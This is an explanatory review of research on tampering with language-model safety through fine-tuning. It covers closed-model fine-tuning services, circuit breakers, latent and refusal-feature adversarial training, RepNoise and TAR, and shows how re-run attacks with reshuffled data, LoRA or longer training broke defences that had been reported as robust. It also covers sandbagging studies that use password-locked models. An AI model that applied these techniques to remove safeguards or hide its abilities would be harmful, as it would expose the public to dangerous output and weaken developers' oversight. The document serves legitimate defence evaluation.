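Providers had improved their defences before these studies. Murphy and colleagues found that attacks published in 2023, including those by Qi and colleagues, no longer worked against the services they tested. They told some of the affected companies about their own findings before publication so that the companies had time to add safeguards.

It is harder to tell what the companies did next. The February study argued that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped its attacks, but warned that no known method guarantees safety against more sophisticated ones. OpenAI now holds back suspicious answers, a control of this type, but its description of the practice does not connect it with the research.

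According to a February 2026 log that a customer posted on OpenAI's forum, in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, OpenAI was still testing a tuned GPT-4.1 mini for refusals after training. That job failed because of an internal error. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported that a dataset that had once passed the safety tests failed them when the same model was retrained on it with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. The tests evidently changed or gave unstable results, but this is no evidence that they became better at catching attacks.

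### Which closed models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the closure, so it does not show that OpenAI was responding to fine-tuning attacks.

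The range of models is also narrow. A customer's post in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, from around May 2026, lists only GPT-4.1 models for training on example answers and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October. If the post is right, that leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and Murphy and colleagues successfully attacked both. Preparing the attack on GPT-4.1 took ten minutes of an engineer's time.

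Existing tuned models will keep working after January until OpenAI retires their base models, so anyone with an undetected harmful version could keep using it for a while, subject to the controls on use. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten training examples. This is no obstacle to an attacker, since ten harmful examples could remove almost all refusals from Llama and Qwen models.

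There is less evidence about the other two companies. Tessl, a software company, wrote in 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but it did not say which versions. Google may have added screening since Murphy and colleagues tested its service. They caution that Gemini's safety behaviour differs substantially between Vertex AI and the Gemini API, so a result from one service may not hold for the other.

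GPT-4.1, from April 2025, is the newest closed model in these studies, so their results apply directly to what OpenAI's remaining customers can tune, but only indirectly to any later Gemini or Claude model. Murphy and colleagues presented the same results at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025.

### Why closed and open models cannot share a ranking

The February study comes closest to a direct comparison, since it attacked an open-weight model alongside three closed ones. All four models scored at most 0.06 before the attacks and above 0.8 afterwards. But the researchers used 100 harmful examples for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 1,500 for the DeepSeek model and 5,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These differences partly reflect what each service would accept, so they do not show how many examples each model needed.

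A comparison between the larger studies has more problems, as the table shows.

| Condition | TamperBench, KDD version | Murphy and colleagues, main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open | Closed |
| Harmful examples per fine-tuning attack | 1,350 | 100 |
| Search for the strongest settings | 40 runs per attack and model | None |
| Limit on lost ability | A tenth of the MMLU-Pro score | None |
| Who could block a run | Nobody | OpenAI and Amazon |

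Cost is one reason for the missing search. A training job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours, compared with about 15 minutes on an open model. Forty runs per attack would cost about $2,000 for each closed model, and the provider could suspend the account partway through. The published scores for closed models are therefore more likely than those for open models to understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Attackers cannot use abliteration or embedding attacks on a closed model, because both need access to its internals.

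Blocked runs distort the comparison too. Bowen and colleagues have no harmfulness scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after training on the harmful answers, because OpenAI disabled the fine-tuned models. Amazon's checks also left gaps in the results for Claude 3 Haiku. If a provider's tests work, the models researchers can score will be less harmful on average than the ones it withheld. Scoring each blocked run as zero would attribute the provider's protection to the model itself, but excluding blocked runs would ignore the protection that customers and the public receive.

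The Gemini results avoid part of this problem because Vertex AI let the harmful data through. Of the results in these studies, they come closest to testing closed weights without the provider's controls, and they show no special resistance. For a fair ranking, each provider would need to run the same attacks on its own models with the controls switched off, then report separately how many of the harmful models and answers its controls would have stopped.

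## Circuit breakers and related training of internal representations

Ordinary safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, so several research groups have trained models on their activations instead of their answers. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer, for each token, to predict the next one. They differ between harmful and harmless text, and training can use that difference.

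The best known of these methods, circuit breakers, makes prompt-based attacks much less successful. But it and three related methods do little against an attacker who fine-tunes the model, although one experiment from 2026 provides evidence to the contrary.

### How circuit breakers work

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, make two copies of a finished chat model. They freeze one as a reference and train the other with LoRA. They aim to make the trained copy's activations useless whenever it processes harmful text, so that it cannot finish a harmful answer even if an attacker gets it to start one.

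The training uses a harmful set, which contains harmful answers, and a retained set, which contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. For Llama, the researchers also put refusals in the retained set so that the model would keep refusing as before. A model that refuses reliably rarely produces the activations that the method needs to change, so the researchers deleted the user's request from harmful examples and kept the answer, which left the model nothing to refuse.

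For harmful text, let *h*₀ be the frozen copy's activation and *h* the trained copy's. The loss is

*L*(harmful) = max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*))

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering this loss therefore turns the harmful activation away from its original direction. The maximum keeps the loss at 0 past a right angle, so training has no reason to turn the activation further.

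For retained text, with activations *g*₀ and *g*, the loss is the distance between the two:

*L*(retained) = ‖*g*₀ − *g*‖

At step *t* of *T*, training minimises a weighted sum, where α sets the overall scale:

*L* = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × *L*(harmful) + α(*t*/2*T*) × *L*(retained)

At the start, all the weight is on the harmful text. The retained text gets a quarter of the weight halfway through training and half at the end. Early training can therefore focus on disrupting the harmful activations, while later training puts more weight on repairing any damage to the rest.

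Suppose an activation has only two numbers. On a sentence from a harmful answer, the frozen copy produces (1, 0), and halfway through training the copy being trained produces (1, 1). The angle between them is 45 degrees, so the cosine and the harmful loss are 0.71. On a harmless sentence, the two copies produce (2, 1) and (2, 1.5), which are 0.5 apart. With α at 1, the total loss is 0.75 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.66. Training can lower this loss by turning the harmful activation to (0, 1) and moving the harmless one back to (2, 1). The later layers then receive nothing along the direction they would have used to continue the harmful sentence, and the model tends to write nonsense.

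Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful activations towards a fixed random direction, but training failed to converge. The right-angle version was more stable. When they gave the defended Llama model the opening of a harmful answer, its activations changed direction sharply before it generated any text.

### What circuit breakers withstood

The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that comes with its own classifier. For some of the attacks, the table shows the percentage of requests for which each model produced harmful content.

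| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama, original | Llama, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Automated search for a harmful prompt ending (GCG) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmful opening supplied for the answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Altered prompt embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered internal activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
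| Average over all ten conditions | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

General ability fell by less than 1% on the main tests. A Mistral model that other researchers had trained specifically against GCG did worse on both counts, with an average of 31.7% and a clear drop in conversation quality. Circuit breakers made the Llama model somewhat overcautious, raising its rate of needless refusals on one test from 2.2% to 6.2%.

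Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers generalised well to attacks they had not trained against, including some that manipulate the model's internals. The method generalised less well to other subjects, as models trained on one category of harm were better protected in that category than in distant ones. They concluded that the method makes models "intrinsically safer" because it removes the ability to produce harmful output instead of blocking particular attacks, but their results support a narrower claim. None of the attacks in the main experiments changed the weights, so those experiments could not show whether the ability was gone or only harder to elicit.

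The result against altered embeddings soon proved too optimistic. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, improved the attack and took several answers to each request instead of one. Their success rate was 100% on both of the published circuit-breaker models, where Zou and colleagues had reported 15.7% and 9.6%. Better optimisation alone raised the rate to between 50% and 60%, and taking several answers raised it to 100%. Counting the best of several answers favours the attacker, but it is realistic for someone running the model at home.

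Schwinn and Geisler found the same 100% attack success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not unique to the method. They argue that an attacker who can set the embeddings freely should nearly always succeed, so a low success rate in a test is a reason to suspect that the attack is flawed.

### Three related methods

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to refuse while its activations are disturbed. For each harmful request, a search looks for the limited change δ to the activations *H* that most favours a compliant answer over a refusal. Training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses despite the change. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, write the goal as

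max over θ of the average of [min over δ of *z*(*H* + δ)]

where *z* measures how strongly the model favours refusal. They tested a published LAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GCG succeeded 9% of the time against it and 27% against the original. LAT helped much less when they removed from the activations the direction that carries refusal, which still succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 53% before.

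Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) is Yu and colleagues' own method, and replaces LAT's slow search with one disturbance that is quick to calculate:

*r* = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The researchers call *r* the refusal feature. They found that four different kinds of jailbreak shifted a model's activations roughly opposite to *r*, and that restoring the feature made the jailbreaks largely fail. ReFAT therefore subtracts *r* from the activations on a share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates *r* every few steps because the direction moves as the weights change. After this training, attacks that removed the refusal feature succeeded 10% of the time on Llama 3 8B, 21% on Mistral 7B and 19% on Gemma 7B, down from 53%, 86% and 93%. This is good evidence that ReFAT resists one kind of tampering,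 and it is the closest of these experiments to a test of abliteration. The defence was weaker against jailbreaks that made the model answer in another language or in heavy slang, unlike the plain English used to derive the refusal feature.

Contrastive representation learning (CRL) extends circuit breakers by controlling where the harmful activations go. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, use a triplet loss, which in its general form is

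max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*)

Here *d* is a distance, *a* is an activation, *p* is an activation that *a* should resemble and *n* is one that it should not. The loss reaches zero once *a* is closer to *p* than to *n* by at least the margin *m*. CRL uses this loss to cluster activations on harmful text, so that different harmful requests produce activations too similar for the model to answer any of them in detail. On Llama 3 8B, CRL reduced the success of two automated prompt attacks to zero and beat circuit breakers. The result for an embedding attack is less certain, because the HarmBench classifier marked 66% of the defended model's answers as harmful and a StrongREJECT grader marked only 12%.

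### What fine-tuning did to these defences

Hossain and colleagues included all four methods in TamperBench. After malicious tampering, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of harmful requests, while the models with circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT and CRL refused between about 9% and 13%. The defended models came from the methods' developers, so faulty reimplementation cannot explain these results.

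Refusal rate could understate the robustness of circuit breakers, which often produce nonsense instead of refusing. But each of these models also scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack, and nonsense would not score that high. Of the four methods, Hossain and colleagues report an improvement only for CRL (called "Triplet" in their February version), and only a partial one.

CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning. After training on ordinary book text, the CRL model averaged 0.26 on StrongREJECT and the undefended model averaged 0.35. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85, and their worst scores were 0.87 and 0.88. CRL might therefore help a company adapt a model without losing its refusals, though the gap is modest.

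TamperBench also trained its own CRL versions of several models, using the original paper's default settings. Under malicious attacks, the averages for the CRL versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.04 of those for the undefended models. TamperBench did not search for better CRL settings, so a stronger version may exist. But Samuel Simko, who developed CRL, and Stephen Casper, who helped develop LAT, are both TamperBench authors and had good reason to test the methods fairly.

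Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether such training removes knowledge or only hides it. They used circuit breakers and seven other methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct lose its knowledge of hazardous biology. This is called unlearning, and they scored it as

(fall in hazardous knowledge − fall in general ability) / (original hazardous knowledge − chance)

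A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on the hazardous subject and has lost no general ability. Circuit breakers lowered accuracy on WMDP-bio, the multiple-choice biology test, from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. General ability fell by about one percentage point, so the score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96, the highest of the eight methods.

The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows the highest accuracy each group of attacks reached. It includes RMU, an older method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction.

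| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |

When tested with prompts, circuit breakers appeared to remove almost all of the knowledge, but tampering restored 40 of the 44 lost points (91%). Adding LAT to RMU did not help either. Fine-tuning was especially effective, although no run lasted more than 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on biology papers without hazardous content raised accuracy by more than 25 points. So little training on such text could hardly have taught the model the answers, which means it must have retained most of them.

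Che and colleagues also attacked nine published versions of the same Llama model that differed in how they handled harmful requests, including one with circuit breakers and one with LAT. Attacks overcame the safety training in every version that had it. Fine-tuning was particularly effective, and worked better than the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was a model that had already been trained to comply with every request.

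Resistance to prompts also poorly predicted resistance to fine-tuning. Across 65 unlearned models, the strongest pattern in how well each attack worked separated fine-tuning on the target subject from all the other attacks. A developer who tests circuit breakers only with better and better prompts could therefore keep getting good results and learn little about what happens after release.

### A locked ability that fine-tuning barely recovered

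The main contrary evidence comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during a test. Researchers study this with password-locked models, which they train to do a task properly only when the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password.

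In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King, in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, added circuit breakers to such a lock. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer school science questions correctly only with the password, then rerouted its activations on prompts without it. They measured success as

recovery = (accuracy after attack − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with password − locked accuracy)

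With the plain lock, fine-tuning recovered 102%, so the attacked model did slightly better than it had with the password. After circuit breakers were added, neither fine-tuning nor several ways of editing activations recovered more than 19%. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly with the password and 5% without it, a 19% recovery would raise its score only to about 20%.

This is a striking difference, but the task was unlike removing refusals. Without the password, the model only had to handle short multiple-choice questions, which the circuit breakers had also been trained on. Harmful requests are far more varied, and Zou and colleagues found that protection weakens as test inputs become less like the training text.

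The attack was probably weaker too. Le and colleagues were mainly testing a way of editing activations and used fine-tuning as a comparison. They don't report searching for the settings that work best against circuit breakers, whereas Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each fine-tuning attack. The result also comes from a single 1.5B model, trained only three or four times. It suggests that circuit breakers can defeat an attack that worked before, but not that they would withstand an attacker who adjusts the attack and tries again.

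The model still had the ability. With the password, its accuracy stayed within four points of what it had been before circuit breaking. When the researchers removed the LoRA matrices that held the circuit breakers, only the password lock remained, and fine-tuning can unlock that. An attacker could not detach these matrices if the developer had merged them into the weights before release. But a small change to the weights would still undo the whole defence, and the fine-tuning in this study did not find that change or an equivalent one.

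The study also gives a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice tests. The researchers edited the activations of a circuit-broken model that another team had released. This seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when they measured only which option the model favoured, but 35% when the model wrote freely, and much of that text was incoherent. Che and colleagues' biology results rely on multiple-choice questions, so they may overstate how much useful help the attacked models could give. TamperBench avoids this problem by scoring written answers, and the circuit-breaker model's safeguards failed there too.

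### Why activations can be easy to move back

Circuit breakers change the activations that a model's current weights produce. Neither of the two losses measures how further training would change those activations, so a model can minimise both losses and still return to its old behaviour after a few steps of fine-tuning. LAT and ReFAT have the same gap, because they train a model to withstand disturbed activations without simulating the changes that fine-tuning makes to its weights.

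The two-number example shows how little an attacker may need to change. Circuit breakers have turned a harmful activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the later layers write the harmful answer only if the first number is large. Fine-tuning can add a single connection that copies the second number into the first:

(0, 1) → (0 + 1, 1) = (1, 1)

The first number is back to 1, and the model can continue its answer. The activation is still 45 degrees from where it began, but an attacker only needs to make the model answer, which doesn't require restoring the original activations.

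This crude repair would also change the harmless activation from (2, 1) to (3, 1), which might damage the model a little. It can't avoid this with only two numbers in each activation. The 8B Llama model has 4,096, so fine-tuning has many more ways to correct harmful activations while hardly affecting harmless ones. The defence may make this easier by moving harmful activations to where activations from harmless text seldom fall.

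Fine-tuning also gets a strong signal from a model that writes nonsense. The slope of the training loss with respect to the wanted token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is *p* − 1, where *p* is the token's probability. If circuit breakers have cut *p* to 0.01, the slope is −0.99, compared with −0.1 at a probability of 0.9. The more thoroughly the defence has disrupted an answer, the harder the first steps of training push to restore it. That push can still fail if the earlier layers turn it into unhelpful changes, which is one possible reason the locked ability recovered poorly.

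The retained set also helps the attacker, because it preserves the grammar, reasoning and general knowledge that a harmful answer needs. After circuit breaking, fine-tuning only has to get the model to use these for harmful requests again. To make that harder, a defence would have to remove the information that harmful answers depend on, as representation noising aims to do, or measure during training what an attacker's updates would achieve, as TAR does.

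## Representation noising and TAR: defences designed against fine-tuning

In 2024, two research groups published defences designed to withstand attackers who have the model's weights. Representation noising (RepNoise) is meant to remove harmful information from a model's activations, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. Both did well in their developers' tests but often failed when another team repeated those tests with small changes. TAR does seem to slow some attacks, while greatly reducing the model's ordinary abilities.

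### How representation noising works

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from the fact that a model computes its answer from its activations. The answer therefore can't contain more information about the request than the activations do. If *X* is the request, *Z* the activations and *Y* the answer, and *I* measures how much information two things share, then

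*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*)

Li and colleagues class RepNoise among the methods that try to make harmful information hard to recover, instead of only keeping a model's answers safe. If a model's activations on harmful text were pure noise, it could not give a useful harmful answer.

The training minimises a sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*(harmless) − β × *L*(harmful) + α × *L*(noise)

*L*(harmless) is the usual loss for predicting the next token in harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. *L*(harmful) is the same loss on harmful answers. Its minus sign means that training raises it, so the model gets worse at producing such answers. *L*(noise) is the distance between the model's activations on harmful text and random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In theory this distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

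*L*(noise) = KL(*p*(*Z* | *X*) ‖ *N*(0, 1))

Suppose an activation is a single number that averages 3 on questions about fraud, with a standard deviation of 1. Its divergence from the noise is then 3²/2 = 4.5. If training lowers the average to 1, the divergence falls to 0.5. At an average of 0, the divergence is 0, and the number can no longer be used to tell that the question was about fraud.

Without the noise term, training mostly changes the last few layers and leaves the harmful information intact in the earlier ones. Rosati and colleagues therefore add noise at every layer. The defence gave no protection when they froze the first ten layers while applying it, but freezing the last third of the layers made little difference.

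The exact divergence is hard to calculate, so the training compares the activations on a group of harmful texts with a sample of noise. This test may be too easy to pass, because the activations can look like noise as a group while each text still has its own repeatable activation, just as an encrypted message looks random but still holds its content. A low noise loss is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

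### What RepNoise achieved in its developers' tests

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three training strengths. A classifier then rated the model's answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The table shows the average rating after the weakest and strongest of these six attacks.

| Defence | Before attack | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
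|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Extra training on refusals | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Extra training on refusals did not help, and the two ordinary losses helped only against the weakest attack. RepNoise stayed at or below 0.13 in all six attacks. It barely affected the model's abilities, since none of seven standard test scores changed by more than two points, and the defended model learned harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

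The defence also protected against kinds of harm it had not been trained on. When the researchers left out one category, such as violent crime, and then attacked the model with examples from it, harmfulness stayed at or below 0.14. But all the categories came from one collection of questions, and a different collection could break the defence. Training against harmful questions also gave no protection against an attack that taught the model to write toxic text. These are serious limits because attackers choose their own data. Rosati and colleagues also acknowledged that an attacker could defeat RepNoise with stronger training and more data.

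### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

RepNoise changes a model in a way meant to hinder later training. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) tests for this resistance directly while the safeguard is being trained. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model. The outer loop measures the damage and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

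The main version of TAR protects against attempts to recover hazardous knowledge. Before the loops begin, Tamirisa and colleagues give the model an ordinary safeguard that pushes its activations on hazardous text towards fixed random vectors. With this safeguard alone, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell to 27%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 62% on average, so nearly all of TAR's resistance must come from the loops.

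If θ is the model's weights and Δ is the change that a simulated attack makes to them, the outer loop minimises

*L* = λ₁ × average of *L*(tamper) at θ + Δ + λ₂ × *L*(retain) at θ

The average is over the simulated attacks. The first loss applies to the attacked copy and the second to the original model. For hazardous knowledge, the first loss is

*L*(tamper) = Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the attacked copy gives to each possible next token *v* in hazardous text. This is the entropy of the prediction with its sign reversed. It is lowest when every token is equally likely, so the outer loop tries to leave the attacker with a model that has no idea what comes next.

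An earlier approach maximised the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but it quickly fell again. When they used entropy as the target instead, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its run.

The second loss protects ordinary ability:

*L*(retain) = −log *p*(harmless text) + ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

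It keeps the model good at predicting harmless text and keeps its activations *h* on that text close to *h*₀, their values before the loops began.

In each iteration, the program copies the current weights and trains the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At regular intervals, it tests the copy on other hazardous text and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect *L*(tamper). It averages these results and discards the copy. It then makes the same calculation for *L*(retain) on the original model, combines the two results and updates the original weights.

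Suppose the model has a single weight, currently 2, and the simulated attack moves it to 1.5. At 1.5 the slope of *L*(tamper) is 0.3, and at 2 the slope of *L*(retain) is −0.2. With λ₁ at 4, λ₂ at 1 and a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

2 − 0.1 × (4 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.2)) = 1.9

The next iteration simulates an attack that starts from 1.9, and the process repeats 750 times.

The calculation is approximate because it applies a slope measured at 1.5 to a weight that is still at 2. An exact method would also work out how moving the starting point changes the attacker's path, which may not be feasible for a model with billions of weights. The approximation is reasonable if attacks from nearby starting points follow similar paths, but it gives less assurance about an attack that follows a very different path.

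Tamirisa and colleagues also made a version that protects refusals. It has the same two loops, but *L*(tamper) is the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

### TAR's original results

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked it with 26 different fine-tuning set-ups for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity. By default, each attack ran for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions for each subject, and the figures marked "after" are averages over the attacks. The "best rival" is whichever of four other defences kept accuracy lowest. The MMLU figures measure general knowledge before any attack and exclude subjects close to the hazardous one.

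| Subject | No defence | Best rival, after | TAR, before | TAR, after | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR lowered biosecurity accuracy by 42 points, and the average attack recovered 7 of them, or 17%. The same attacks recovered 86% of the accuracy removed by RMU, an older unlearning method. TAR also lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.5 to 12.6 points. A gentler version, with λ₁ at 1 instead of 4, kept MMLU at 62.5%, but its biosecurity accuracy rose to 39.9% after attack. Compared with this version, the stronger setting scored nearly 8 points lower on MMLU and less than 5 points lower on biosecurity after attack.

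TAR did best against attacks like those in its training. One kind of attack, which fine-tuned the model on two sorts of data in turn, had broken earlier versions and raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After the researchers added a short simulation of this attack to TAR's inner training loop, accuracy under the full attack was only 29.7%. They present this as proof that developers can patch weaknesses, but developers can do so only for attacks that someone has thought of before release.

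Tamirisa and colleagues themselves warned that TAR's resistance varied against LoRA-type attacks and against some learning rates not used in training. The simulated attacks in training all used full fine-tuning. This gap matters in practice because many attackers would try LoRA first.

The results for refusals were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test prompts on average, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. Before any attack, it gave harmful answers more often than the original (31.4% against 14.7%), and its score for conversation quality had dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. RepNoise reached 74.5% in the same tests, an early sign that it might not resist fine-tuning well, although that version was built on the older Llama 2.

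### Repeating the tests with a different shuffle

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated these evaluations on the two groups' released models. They tested only fine-tuning attacks, which both groups had said their defences could withstand, and began by changing the original evaluations as little as possible.

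Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise using the model, code, data and training settings of its developers, Rosati and colleagues. The original code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so the attack had no randomness. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training strengths, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended Llama model. The original low scores fell within the range of the new ones, so they were real but lucky for the defence.

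TAR also proved weaker than its developers had reported. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on biosecurity knowledge five times each. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack passed 60%, not far below the undefended model's accuracy of about 70%.

An evaluator learns very little about such a defence from a single run. Suppose an attack works one time in five. An evaluator who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold, but an attacker who runs it five times and keeps the best result has a 67% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.8⁵).

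TAR's developers later found out why their tests had missed this. They had meant to shuffle the data differently each time, but a widely used software library overrode their choice. The test attacks therefore presented their examples in the same orders as the simulated attacks TAR had been trained to resist.

### Other errors in the original evaluations

Some of the original attacks were also weaker than they should have been. The RepNoise code trained the attacker's model to predict the questions and the blank padding after each answer as well as the answers, so only part of the training went towards the answers. When Qi and colleagues switched to a standard training library and trained the model to predict only the answers, the attacks became more consistent and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Standard software also made attacks on TAR more reliable. Bugs in newly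 written attack code may therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

The RepNoise test had a data problem too. About 75% of its test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, so a good score could reflect the particular questions the model had seen. Qi and colleagues built new sets with no overlap from the same source, and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models after attack. Even with the overlap, shuffling alone had been enough to break the defence.

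Small changes to the attack greatly weakened TAR's protection. Qi and colleagues examined training and found that TAR made the first few steps so unstable that they often wrecked the attacked model. A common adjustment steadied those steps, and the attack then recovered most of the biosecurity knowledge every time, with no noticeable increase in computing. This looks like the problem TAR's developers tried to avoid by choosing entropy as their target. Studying how a defence works can therefore lead evaluators to a strong attack much faster than trying settings at random.

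The developers' reporting hid some failures. The first version of the TAR paper counted 28 attackers, but 20 of them were the same method on the same data with different settings, and only two used LoRA. Both groups of researchers found that LoRA largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave a model at 30% accuracy and two raise it to 70%, the average is 33%. That looks like success, although anyone who uses either of those two attacks can beat the defence. Adding more variations of a failed attack would lower the average and make the defence look even stronger.

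The format of the questions also affected the scores. The usual test shows a model each question as plain text and checks which answer letter it gives the highest probability. The first released TAR model scored about 25% this way. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's chat format and read the full written answers, it scored over 45% without any attack. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to biology material accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. They removed it and released a second model, which scored near 25% in both formats.

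### Whether the information was gone

RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove harmful information from a model. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if the information is gone, training on unrelated data should not bring it back. When they fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, it largely regained its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could withstand such attacks, another result that depended on how the test was done.

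Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on ordinary biology text, which covers knowledge the defence was supposed to preserve. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions. The text is somewhat related to hazardous biology, so this result is weaker evidence than the one for RepNoise. But under some settings, the same training also restored the model's accuracy on chemical weapons and hacking, which ordinary biology could hardly have taught it. The simplest explanation is that the knowledge was still in the weights and the defence had blocked the model from using it.

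Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They fixed the shuffling error, repeated every attack with three different orders and confirmed that results vary at 1,000 steps. They also found that the defence held against nearly all their attackers for 500 steps, which is the basis of the results in the table above. The re-test ran for 1,000 steps, so it doesn't directly contradict that finding. But it shows that an attacker can get past TAR by training for twice as long and trying more than once, which is little extra work for anyone who can already fine-tune the model.

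### What TAR did to the model before any attack

Qi and colleagues also ran a wider range of tests on the second TAR model than its developers had. The table compares it with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct when neither model has been attacked.

| Test | Original model | TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
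| Writing short programs | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests complied with (Sorry-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful answers to a second set of requests | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The proportional loss of ability is by far the smallest on MMLU, the developers' main measure. MMLU only requires a model to rank four letters correctly. The other three ability tests require it to write a solution, where one bad token can spoil everything that follows, and the TAR model often lapsed into strings of unrelated words and symbols. The model could hardly do school maths any more, but a developer who relied on MMLU would have concluded that the defence had only lowered scores by about ten points.

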